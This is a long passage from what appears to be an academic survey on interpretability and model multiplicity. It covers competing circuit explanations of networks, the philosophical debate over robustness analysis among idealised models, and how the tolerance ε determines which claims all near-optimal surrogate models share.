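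A different intervention on the same neurons can also change what they seem to do. In another experiment, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Together, the two results support the claim that the model needs a roughly constant signal from these neurons, whereas zeroing alone might have suggested that they store facts about particular capitals.

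Adding tests narrows the family only if the remaining candidates behave differently under some test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes structurally different circuits that are functionally interchangeable, so testing their behavior won't distinguish them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis, found that its circuits were not interchangeable. A further test could rule out some circuits like those.

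### When the class is too flexible

Richer tests don't help if the class of explanations is flexible enough to fit any result. A variable in an algorithm needn't correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often search for it with an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm perfectly on interchange interventions if any such map is allowed. Even language models with random weights passed these tests on the John-and-Mary task.

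The usual response is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this isn't always enough. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer is a direction n that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Let g be the new neuron's value, and rotate the coordinates so that one axis is g + n and the other is g − n. Now replace the first coordinate with its value from another sentence and keep the second. If both subjects are singular, n changes by half the difference in g, because

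$$n_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(g_{\text{other}} + n) - (g - n)\big] = n + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_{\text{other}} - g)$$

If the difference is large enough, swapping a man for a woman turns "is" into "are", and the model appears to choose verbs by gender. Changing only the gender neuron in this imagined model would expose the mistake, but the standard test doesn't include that intervention. The paper reports false features of this kind in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

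Restricting the class therefore requires an assumption about how networks store information, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. Researchers seldom state it. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would make its causal claims identifiable. Many instead supported their claims with scores such as faithfulness, which Lin and Liu argue do not establish identification.

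### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Another way to narrow the class is to prefer simple explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with a case in which two research groups proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid. They argue that researchers should choose between such explanations as other scientists do, by looking for signs of truth such as simplicity and success on new data. They also recommend explanations that are hard to vary. Formally, an explanation E should be a local maximum of

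$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where k measures complexity, so that no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity. This counts against an explanation that someone has patched up to accommodate each awkward result.

Simplicity is hard to use as a test because it can be measured in several ways, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. The number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it may rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues add that one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and that simplicity didn't narrow the options to one explanation in their experiments.

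*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a more basic objection. Swapping A and B leaves the two-pathway network unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that ignores the nodes' names must give {A} and {B} the same score. A Bayesian who starts with equal confidence in both will also stay equally confident, because the ordinary test never favors either one.

Choosing the simplest circuit can also give the wrong answer. On the ordinary test, it means preferring {A} or {B} to {A, B}, but only {A, B} passes once the interventions are added. It is therefore safer to add the tests first and then use simplicity to remove parts that make no difference in any of them.

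### Reporting everything that survives

If several explanations still tie, the paper recommends reporting the whole set, which it calls the equivalence class. With limited data, the set includes every explanation the data can't rule out. For the two-pathway network under the ordinary test, a researcher would report that either pathway suffices and that the data are consistent with both.

The unanimity rule would report only that the circuit contains A or B. Readers can derive this claim from the full list of candidates, but they can't recover the list from the claim. The list also shows where the candidates' predictions differ, which helps identify the next test to run. But nobody can read through 45,500 interpretations, and for a language model nobody can even list all the circuits, so a few shared claims may be the only practical summary.

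However, some facts about the network follow from the list without being true of any one surrogate. {A} and {B} both pass and the empty circuit fails, so the network has a backup. Deleting either node changes nothing, but deleting both stops the behaviour. Neither {A} nor {B} has a backup, so a rule that keeps only the surrogates' shared properties discards this fact. It also takes little searching to establish, since two circuits with no shared parts are enough to show that no single part is indispensable.

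## The philosophical debate over agreement among false models

The idea of trusting what many imperfect models agree on is older than the work on Rashomon sets. Philosophers of science call it robustness analysis. The models are equations or simulations that represent something in the world, such as a lake or an economy, and all of them are false in some respects because they leave things out and simplify the rest. Philosophers and the scientists who use robustness analysis have argued for decades about whether agreement among such models is a reason to believe what the models agree on.

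### Levins and the intersection of lies

The classic statement is Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins thought a complete model of an ecosystem would be useless. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure, and nobody could make sense of the solution. So biologists simplify, but then they can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins's remedy was to build several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and when such models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

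His example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live in a wide range of conditions, often because the population contains several distinct types. To see why this might be so, suppose that conditions are wet 60% of the time and dry 40%. A wet specialist multiplies by 1.8 in wet conditions and by 0.2 in dry ones, and a dry specialist does the reverse. If wet and dry patches lie side by side and every individual meets both, growth depends on the weighted average of the two factors. Wet specialists then multiply by 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16 per generation, and an even mixture by only 1.0, so specialists do better. But if whole generations are wet or dry, the growth factors multiply over time. Wet specialists then average 1.8^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 0.75, per generation and die out, while a population that always contains half of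 each type stays the same size.

Levins derived the result from three models. One resembles this example, with two separate environments and a set of possible types. Another has a continuous range of environments and gives the species a fixed total amount of fitness to spread over them. When conditions vary over time, the best strategy is to spread fitness in proportion to how often each condition occurs, so a more variable environment leads to a broader niche. These two models find only the best possible population and ignore whether inheritance would let a species reach it. Levins therefore added a model with one gene in two variants, which also gave broader niches when the environment was varied enough.

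He also gave an example of a result that isn't robust, which is that species with a higher intrinsic growth rate r have smaller average populations. This follows from the standard equation for a population x that can grow to a limit K,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K-x)}{K}$$

and another biologist had derived it from a quite different model of many predators and prey, with no K at all. But Levins noticed that in both models a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended r to mean and which may not be true of real species. The result can also be reversed by subtracting a term px for deaths from outside predators. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is larger. So two different-looking models had agreed because of a questionable feature that they shared.

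### Many ways of finding the same thing

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) extended the idea beyond models. People trust that an object is real when they can both see and touch it, and scientists trust a measurement when different instruments give the same value. Wimsatt regards deriving one theorem from several sets of assumptions as another case of this.

He supports this with a calculation. Suppose that each step in an argument has a probability p₀ of being wrong, independently of the others. A chain of m steps is sound with probability (1 − p₀)^m, so ten steps that are each 90% reliable make an argument that is only 35% reliable. But if there are m separate ways to reach a conclusion, the probability that all of them fail is

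$$p_p = p_0^m$$

If three independent arguments are each 90% reliable, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Wimsatt concludes that scientists are better off with many short, overlapping arguments than with one long deduction from a few axioms.

The calculation depends on the different routes being independent. Wimsatt requires at least partial independence and warns of "illusory robustness" when people wrongly assume it. Most of the later debate is about whether models of the same thing can ever meet this requirement.

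### Orzack and Sober's three cases

The best-known attack on Levins is by Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. As Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reconstructs their argument, they suppose that each of the models M₁ to Mₙ implies a result R, and ask what follows in three situations. Since R is true whenever any of the models is true,

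$$\Pr(R) \ge \Pr(M_1 \text{ or } M_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } M_n)$$

If the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, the right-hand side is 1 and R is certain. Agreement is useful here because the modeller needn't know which model is true. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023), a survey of the debate, gives an example based on Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Simulated residents from two groups move around a checkerboard according to who their neighbours are, and the groups end up apart even if each resident wants only a third of the neighbours to be of their own group. The modeller can vary how far the residents look when they judge a neighbourhood. If a result holds at every range, and the model with the right range describes a real city correctly, the result holds for that city, and nobody has to measure how far its residents look.

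If the modeller knows that all the models are false, the right-hand side is 0 and the inequality gives no support to R. False assumptions can imply true or false conclusions, and different false models can imply the same doubtful one, as the two models that linked high growth rates to small populations did. Weisberg points out that robustness analysis is supposed to help in this situation, since modellers use it when all their models are idealised.

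In the remaining case, the modeller doesn't know whether any of the models is true. R is then at least as probable as the claim that the set contains a true model. The models' agreement may therefore give R some support, but the modeller needs other evidence to judge how much.

Orzack and Sober also asked what it means for models to be independent. Schupbach reviews their answers in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*. The models can't be logically independent, because they often contradict each other. For example, if mating is random in one model and like mates with like in another, they can't both be true. The models can't be statistically independent either, because Levins requires them to share a biological assumption. When one model gives the result, the shared assumption may be the reason, which makes the next model more likely to give it too. Orzack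 and Sober therefore worried that robustness might reflect only "something common among the frameworks" and nothing about the world.

### Levins's reply

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected that they had treated each model as simply true or false, when a useful model is partly true. He split each model into a core C, which they all share, and a variable part Vᵢ, which differs from model to model. If every model implies R, then

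$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } V_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R$$

If the variable parts cover every admissible possibility, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. If they cover only a wide range of possibilities, one can say that C usually implies R. Levins thought this unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology. He denied that the method could find truth without observation, which is needed to choose the core and the plausible variable parts, and later to test the predictions.

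This is a good answer when one of the variable parts must be true, as with a growth rate that must have some value. But if the core is also true, then one of the models is true, and Orzack and Sober already accepted the inference in that case. The answer is less convincing when every variable part is known to be false. If one model has predators that can eat without limit and another has a prey population that can grow without limit, "V₁ or V₂" is also false, so the formula doesn't apply.

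### Weisberg and the Volterra principle

Weisberg's reply separates finding a connection between C and R from showing that it holds in nature. His example is a model of predators and prey from the 1920s. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. If r falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and m rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average number of predators falls by 20%, but the average number of prey rises by 50% because the pesticide also kills their predators.

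To check this result, called the Volterra principle, Weisberg adds a limit K on the prey population. The ratio of predators to prey changes from rb/m to

$$\frac{rb}{m}\left(1 - \frac{m}{abK}\right)$$

which still falls when r falls or m rises. The principle also survives when each predator can eat only so much. By contrast, the original model's prediction that both populations will oscillate forever disappears as soon as one adds the limit K.

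Weisberg describes robustness analysis as four steps. The modeller finds a result that a varied group of models share, looks for the common structure that produces it, states what this structure corresponds to in nature, and investigates what would stop the structure from producing the result. The outcome is a conditional claim, for example, that a general pesticide will favour the prey, other things being equal, if predators and prey control each other's numbers as they do in the models. To apply this claim to a real lake, someone must still show that the structure exists there and that nothing interferes with it.

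Robustness analysis identifies the conditional claim but doesn't confirm it. Even the conditional claim is about nature, so it needs some support from observation. Weisberg thinks this support comes from "low-level confirmation", which is the evidence, mostly from past successes, that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of system.

He goes further in one passage, arguing that if a sufficiently varied set of models all share a structure, the real system very likely has it too. This seems too strong, because modellers decide what to put in their models and may all have made the same mistake.

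### Ruling out particular simplifications

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend the practice in economics. They distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes it is about, from its tractability assumptions, which serve only to make the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when modellers replace one tractability assumption with another, it probably doesn't depend on either.

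Some economic models predict that firms will cluster in one region when transport costs are low, market power is strong and large-scale production is much cheaper. One version assumes that transport costs rise linearly with distance, and another assumes "iceberg" costs, where a fraction of the goods "melts" on the journey. Both versions predict clustering, although both assumptions are false. Kuorikoski and colleagues count the assumptions as independent because there is no prior reason to think that they would distort the result in the same way. The models may share everything else, including the realistic assumption that it costs more to ship goods further.

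They don't claim this is a substitute for data. Agreement increases confidence only if the substantial assumptions are already reasonably realistic, and it supports only the connection between those assumptions and the result.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova criticised an earlier version of this account in *Buyer Beware* (2011), which Kuorikoski and colleagues quote at length. They argued that some false assumptions always remain untested, so scientists can't conclude that the models have captured a real causal mechanism. In a well-known model of how forests change, for instance, the modeller tested the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but didn't test other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also doubted that the models are independent, since modellers draw their assumptions from a standard toolbox and may select the ones that preserve a favourite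 theorem. In their view, robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that every model keeps some false assumptions, so this standard would rule out learning about causes from any model. They agree that testing a single assumption, as in the forest model, isn't enough. As for selection, they expect economists to have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile, so a result that survives for years has probably faced real attempts to break it. That is plausible where rivals try different assumptions, but this rivalry doesn't test an assumption that the whole field accepts without question. Kuorikoski and colleagues say they share this concern to some extent.

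The obvious remedy is to rebuild the model in a different kind of mathematics. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman did this for the Volterra principle, replacing the equations with a simulation of individual animals, and got the same result. But Houkes and colleagues argue that if a simulation fails to show the principle, modellers may decide it is too crude and build a better one. The final agreement then depends partly on when the modellers chose to stop.

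### Agreement that eliminates rival explanations

Schupbach abandons independence altogether in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, arguing that the models and experiments in good robustness analyses are often very similar to each other. Two predator-prey models may differ in just one simplification, so learning that one is misleading should make us suspect the other. He instead judges a new model or experiment by whether it could have exposed a rival explanation of the result.

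His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual shape was the cause. He tried pollen from other plants, and it jiggled too. To test whether the cause was a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which also jiggled. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. The best remaining explanation was that the molecules of the liquid are in constant motion. Most of these experiments were nearly identical, but each changed a feature that a rival explanation depended on.

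Let H be the favoured explanation, H′ a rival, and E the results so far. A new test discriminates between H and H′ if its result Rₙ is nearly certain given H and E, and nearly impossible given H′ and E. Suppose that H has a probability of 50%, H′ has 30%, and all other explanations together have 20%. If Rₙ occurs, H′ is practically eliminated. If the other explanations also predicted Rₙ, their probability rises from 20% to about 29%, and that of H rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. H gains more when the eliminated rival was more probable. A test that eliminates no explanation adds no support for H, even if it looks very different from the earlier tests.

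Failures of agreement are informative for the same reason. Early electron microscope images showed a bag-shaped structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Biologists later found that it appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways, and concluded that the preparation was creating it.

Schupbach thinks this account covers models as well as experiments. If the Volterra principle still appears in a model where prey can hide, the unrealistic assumption that they can't hide wasn't producing it. This seems right, but it rules out only an explanation of why the equations behave as they do. Each of Brown's experiments observed real particles in water, whereas a new predator-prey model adds no observations of animals. We need separate evidence to show that real predators and prey resemble what the models have in common.

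### Why models aren't like bathroom scales

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues against the intuition that agreement among models would be too great a coincidence if the conclusion were false. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to be wrong. The readings match because the person's weight causes them. But a fact about real fish does not cause an equation to have a particular solution, so the truth of the conclusion would not explain why several models with false assumptions all reach it.

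Harris then examines the probabilities. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, and each model has a 90% chance of giving the result if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it's false. One positive result triples the odds and raises the probability to 75%. Five independent positive results multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and raise it to 99.6%. But if the other four models were certain to do whatever the first one does, the probability would stay at 75%. How much the extra results add therefore depends on whether the results are independent given that the hypothesis is true, and also given that it's false.

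On Harris's reading, Kuorikoski and colleagues' original argument requires the models' results to be independent given that R is true of the real system, but the results aren't independent. Suppose we know that pesticides favour prey in a real lake, but not why. If one model with the core C gives this result, we have new reason to think that C produces it, and so to expect it from the next model with C. This doesn't happen with the scales, because we already know that scales respond to weight.

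Harris considers a better version in which the hypothesis is that R depends on C in the real world. Someone who already accepts this expects every model with C to give R, so one more success is less surprising. But the models usually share simplifications as well as the core, and then one model's success still makes another's more likely. Even if they share none, one model's success can make another's less likely. Suppose two models use different formulas for how fast predators catch prey, and at most one formula can be roughly right. Success with one formula is then some evidence that the other is wrong, and so that the other model may not give R.

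These arguments show that one can't simply multiply probabilities as Wimsatt did. Agreement can still add some support when the results are only partly dependent, but estimating how much requires knowing how the models depend on each other, which is rarely possible.

### Climate models

The highest-stakes case is climate science. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading journals that found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement between models for confidence in their results. A global climate model combines well-tested physics, such as the laws of fluid motion and heat, with approximate formulas for processes too small for it to calculate directly. Models differ in these formulas and in their numerical methods, but research centres borrow code from each other, and some models were developed from the same older model.

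Elisabeth Lloyd defends the use of agreement among climate models. She points to 14 models that all include rising greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming, and argues that their success supports the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming in the real world. In her view, the models also have to reproduce the observed climate, and their differing assumptions should have evidence of their own.

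In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012), which Harris quotes, James Justus objected to Lloyd's use of a theorem about independent pieces of evidence. He considered treating each model as a piece of evidence for the core C. Each model assumes C and therefore entails it, but this is no reason to believe C. Different climate models also contradict each other, so the probability that two of them are both true is zero, and one can't calculate what would follow if they were.

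Harris answers that the evidence should be the models' results, not the models. Two contradictory models can output the same temperature curve, and if that curve matches the thermometer record, the match may support what the models have in common. This removes the logical problem, but the models may still share errors. Suppose that each of 14 models has a 20% chance of being wrong about some prediction. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 14 are wrong would be 0.2¹⁴, or about one in six billion. If the models fall into three families whose members always err together, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all 14 also share a formula that has a 5% chance of making them all wrong, the chance is at least 5%, and adding more models with the same formula won't reduce it below that.

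In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker questioned whether agreement among climate models gives special weight to their predictions. She considered several arguments that it does and found that the models of the time didn't meet the arguments' conditions. So when those models agreed on an interesting claim about future climate change, none of the arguments showed that the claim was likely to be true or that scientists should be much more confident in it.

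Lloyd and Parker can both be largely right, because they focus on different claims. The claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet follows from well-supported physics, and the models can be checked against past warming. A prediction about rainfall in one region in 2080 depends much more on the models' approximate formulas, and there is no record to check it against. Agreement among models is weakest as evidence for predictions of this kind, though these are the ones where people are most tempted to rely on it.

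### What each side requires

Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that agreement among models isn't evidence about the world on its own. For example, several models might all predict that a general pesticide will leave a fruit grower with more pests than before, by killing the insects that eat them. On this view, the models' agreement alone wouldn't give the grower evidence that this will happen. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed.

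Orzack and Sober would want a reason to think that at least one of the models is true of the orchard. Levins would need only evidence that pests and predators control each other's numbers there, and a set of models whose other assumptions cover most of the possibilities. Weisberg would want the same evidence about the orchard and a check that no other factor, such as predators flying in from next door, interferes.

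Kuorikoski and colleagues require that the core assumptions be realistic and that there be no reason to expect the models' simplifications to distort the result in the same way. Schupbach accepts nearly identical models, as long as each plausible alternative explanation of their agreement has been tested with a model that could have ruled it out. Harris asks for an argument, specific to these models, for why they would all give this answer if it were true. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova would treat the agreement as a suggestion worth testing. The grower could test it by spraying half the orchard and counting the insects.

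## How the faithfulness tolerance decides what counts as shared

In the debate about robustness, modellers mostly decide informally which models are good enough to include. With surrogates, the researcher decides by choosing a number, the tolerance ε, and this choice can determine which properties the surrogates share.

### Larger sets, fewer shared claims

If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every surrogate within ε₁ of the network is also within ε₂ of it, so R(ε₁) ⊆ R(ε₂). Any claim that is true of every surrogate in the larger set is therefore true of every surrogate in the smaller one, just as it would be for a sample of surrogates. Raising the tolerance can remove shared claims but can't add any, as long as the smaller set isn't empty.

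The set of equally faithful surrogates is empty when the tolerance ε is below the mismatch of the best surrogate. Suppose the best tree disagrees with a lender's network on 6% of applicants and the auditor sets ε at 5%. No tree qualifies, so neither "every good tree uses marital status" nor "no good tree uses marital status" has a counterexample. Software that only looks for counterexamples would report both claims. Fisher and colleagues avoid this by measuring ε from a reference model that is in the set.

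### The range formula

For linear surrogates and squared error, one can calculate exactly how fast claims disappear. Let x be the vector of inputs, w·x a surrogate with weights w, and w* the weights that match the network g best. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the inputs, so the mismatch splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g(x) - w\cdot x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g(x) - w^*\cdot x)^2] + (w - w^*)^T A\,(w - w^*)$$

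where A = E[xxᵀ] is the inputs' second-moment matrix. The first part is the lowest mismatch any linear surrogate can have. Let τ be the excess tolerance, which is ε minus that lowest mismatch. The Rashomon set then contains every w with (w − w*)ᵀA(w − w*) ≤ τ, which is an ellipsoid around w*.

Now take any quantity a·w that is linear in the weights, such as one weight or the difference between two. Substituting u = A^{1/2}(w − w*) turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √τ, and a·w becomes a·w* + (A^{−1/2}a)·u. This is largest when u points in the same direction as A^{−1/2}a, and smallest when it points the opposite way, so the range is

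$$a\cdot w^* \;\pm\; \sqrt{\tau}\,\sqrt{a^T A^{-1} a}$$

Laberge and colleagues used this formula for their house prices. The width depends on the inputs and the excess tolerance but not on the network, so a researcher can calculate it before running the network.

### Two correlated inputs

Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The output's variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The best linear surrogate is the network itself, with no mismatch. Let the excess tolerance be 0.19, which is 5% of the output's variance. The matrix in the formula is

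$$A^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the weight on x₁, a = (1, 0) and aᵀA⁻¹a = 1/0.19. The range is 1 ± √(0.19/0.19), so the weight can be anything from 0 to 2. The surrogate at the lower end is 1.9x₂, which doesn't use x₁ but still accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output. The surrogate at the upper end is 2x₁ + 0.1x₂.

For the sum of the weights, a = (1, 1) and aᵀA⁻¹a = 0.2/0.19, so the sum ranges over 2 ± √0.2, or 1.55 to 2.45. The surrogates roughly agree on the sum, much as trees A and B agreed on "marital status or tax filing", but they differ on the individual weights.

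For the difference between the weights, the range is 0 ± √3.8, or about −1.95 to 1.95. The range is centred on zero, so any positive tolerance admits some surrogates that give x₁ more weight and others that give x₂ more. That is reasonable here, because the network weights them equally. But if the network computed 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, it would be true that x₁ has the larger weight, yet this would no longer hold for every surrogate once the tolerance reached an excess error of 0.008, about 0.2% of the output's variance. Most people would consider that tolerance very strict.

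The range of possible weights grows with the square root of the tolerance, so even a small tolerance allows a wide range. A quarter of the tolerance in the example, 1.25% of the variance, already lets the weight on x₁ vary from 0.5 to 1.5. Correlation between the inputs matters just as much. If they were uncorrelated, a tolerance of 5% of the variance would keep the weight between 0.68 and 1.32.

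*ElliCE* (2026) extends the approach to other models by approximating the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid, with the matrix H of the loss's second derivatives in place of A. It aims to find changes that would get a rejected applicant approved. A change that turns the applicant's data into x passes if the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives x, θ̂·x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x), is still above the cut-off. Here θ̂ is the best model's weights. The approximation is based on the shape of the loss near the best model, so it is less trustworthy as ε grows.

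### Most good surrogates are barely good

The number of surrogates grows much faster with ε than these ranges do. With p weights, the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to τ^{p/2}. If p is 100, 99.5% of the volume is surrogates that use more than nine-tenths of the excess tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves something similar for models that make yes/no decisions on N records. The number of good models grows roughly like B(ε)^N, where B rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 at a very large tolerance.

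An average over the whole set, or a count of how many members support a claim, therefore mostly describes surrogates that only just qualified. Changing ε replaces nearly all of them with others. The unanimity rule is less sensitive to such changes, because its result for a claim changes only once, at the tolerance where the first exception appears.

### Choosing ε by how much is left to say

A claim shared by all the good surrogates is true of the network if at least one of them matches the network on the property in question, so the tolerance ε should be large enough to include such a surrogate. A larger ε is also safe, but it leaves fewer shared claims. Nobody can calculate the minimum ε without already knowing the property.

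Laberge and colleagues choose ε with an error-utility curve. With d features, the best-fitting model alone would support d statements about signs for each input and d(d − 1)/2 about which of two features matters more. The house-price data has 15 features, which makes 120 statements per house. The utility u(ε) is the fraction of these statements, over all inputs, that still appear in the partial orders at tolerance ε. They plot u(ε) and look for an "elbow", where a steep fall levels off. For house prices, this led them to a tolerance of $200 above the lowest error. For the income data, they accepted an error rate of up to 17%, about three percentage points above the best, which kept 54% of the statements.

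Each statement breaks at one tolerance, so u(ε) is the fraction of statements that break at a tolerance above ε. Just after an elbow, few statements are breaking, so a slightly larger ε would leave the list much the same. This is a good reason for using the elbow, since nobody can justify a tolerance of $200 over one of $210. But the curve measures only whether the surrogates agree with each other, and it could have an elbow at a tolerance too small to include any surrogate that is right about the network.

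They also used the curve to choose the model family. Versions with curves of polynomial degree one, two and three had about the same test error, and they picked degree two because its utility fell most slowly. This criterion favours the family that leaves the most to report, whether or not its agreement is correct. They describe ε as a compromise between exploring the alternatives and not "always" abstaining, and say it isn't clear what a good value is.

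The 2% tolerance for COMPAS needed less justification because the aim was only to show that some nearly optimal models disagree about race. A claim that fails at 2% also fails at 5% and 10%, so an arbitrary small tolerance is enough to refute it.

### A fixed percentage

Many researchers accept every model within some percentage of the best. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses 5% of the best validation error so that results are comparable across data sets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* uses 15%, after trying a range of tolerances on house-price data and finding that the set stayed at 16 models from about 10% onwards. That stability is little help in choosing ε, because the candidates were 85 trained models, and all 16 in the set were of one type, which performed far better than the others. A set that included every possible model of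 that type would have kept growing as ε increased.

Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the best surrogate's mismatch oddly gives more leeway when that surrogate fits worse. If the best surrogate disagrees with the network on 10% of inputs, a 5% rule accepts surrogates that disagree on up to 10.5%. If the best disagrees on 0.2%, the limit is 0.21%, and if it matches perfectly, there is no leeway. This makes some sense, because when a family fits badly, the surrogate that is right about a given property may be further from the best one. But there is no particular reason to expect that surrogate to fall within the 5% limit.

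Fisher and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how such a rule can fail. They fitted straight-line models to outcomes from a curved function plus noise, and set ε at 10% of the noise variance. Their intervals contained the function's true reliance on each input at least 95% of the time, as intended, when the curvature was mild or moderate. They fell short of 95% when it was strong, mainly because no model within ε relied on the inputs as much as the true function did. With real data, an analyst wouldn't know whether ε was large enough.

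*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls the choice of ε "application dependent". This makes sense when choosing a model to use, since a hospital, for example, can decide how much accuracy it would give up for a simpler model. But the hospital's preferences don't affect which inputs an existing network uses. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) bases the choice on test data instead, using the ε at which the good models' combined predictions are most accurate (0.016 in its example). However, the set that predicts best may leave out a surrogate that would refute a false claim.

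### Statistical tests of equal performance

Another approach is to count models as equally good unless the data show otherwise. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, did this with 1,000 medical image classifiers, in groups of 50 whose members differed only in some of their random starting weights. They computed a confidence interval for each model's error rate and accepted the 998 models whose intervals overlapped with that of the best model in their group.

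The resulting ε depends heavily on the number of validation images. For breast ultrasound, with 78 images, the best model of one type was wrong on 5.1%, and a model had to be wrong on 21.8% before it counted as worse. For retinal scans, with 10,832 images, the corresponding figures were 2.0% and 2.6%.

Which models count as equally faithful also depends on the test. Checking whether intervals overlap doesn't account for the models being tested on the same images. McNemar's test does, by counting only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For one type of model on abdominal scans, Lockfisch and colleagues found that only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best by this test, although the interval method had accepted all but two of the 50.

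The model confidence set, which *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) describes, needs no ε. The procedure tests whether all the candidates are equally good, drops one if it finds a difference, and repeats until it finds none. The remaining set contains the best model or models with a chosen level of confidence.

All these methods are designed to find the best model despite limited data. A researcher studying a network can generate more inputs, and as they accumulate, the tests reject every surrogate even slightly worse than the best. This is the right outcome if the network belongs to the family, because, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, a tolerance of zero then leaves only the true function as the data grow. Otherwise, the best surrogate may be wrong about the property, and more inputs only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion. In Fisher and colleagues'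 simulation, larger samples generally made the failures worse. A test can therefore justify a margin for sampling error, but the researcher still has to decide how much real mismatch to allow.

### Other choices that work like a tolerance

Changing the error measure can change which surrogates pass, even if ε stays the same. In the correlated example, the surrogate 1.9x₂ just passes a limit of 5% of the output's variance. Suppose instead that the network approves an applicant when x₁ + x₂ is positive, the surrogate does so when 1.9x₂ is positive, and the auditor counts disagreements. If the inputs are normally distributed, the two disagree on about 7% of applicants, so the surrogate fails a 5% limit. If the limit applied to the largest error over all inputs, the only linear surrogate that would pass is x₁ + x₂ itself.

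The choice of inputs can matter even more. If the auditor generates x₁ and x₂ independently, the mismatch of 1.9x₂ rises from 0.19 to 1.81, or from 5% of the output's variance to about 90%. Even removing a few inputs can matter as much as a large change in ε. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) gives a rule for trees whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best. To include every tree that would be within ε′ after removing a given fraction k of the data, it is enough to set

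$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon' + \frac{(2 + \varepsilon')\,k}{\text{best score}}$$

Removing a fraction k of the records can't change any tree's error rate by more than k. If the best score is 0.2 and ε′ is 5%, guarding against the removal of any 1% of the records means raising the tolerance to about 15%.

Limits on surrogate size also change the set. If the auditor allows only one input per surrogate, the set in the correlated example is empty until the allowed excess error reaches 0.19, when 1.9x₁ and 1.9x₂ both enter. Every surrogate then ignores one of the inputs, although the network uses both.

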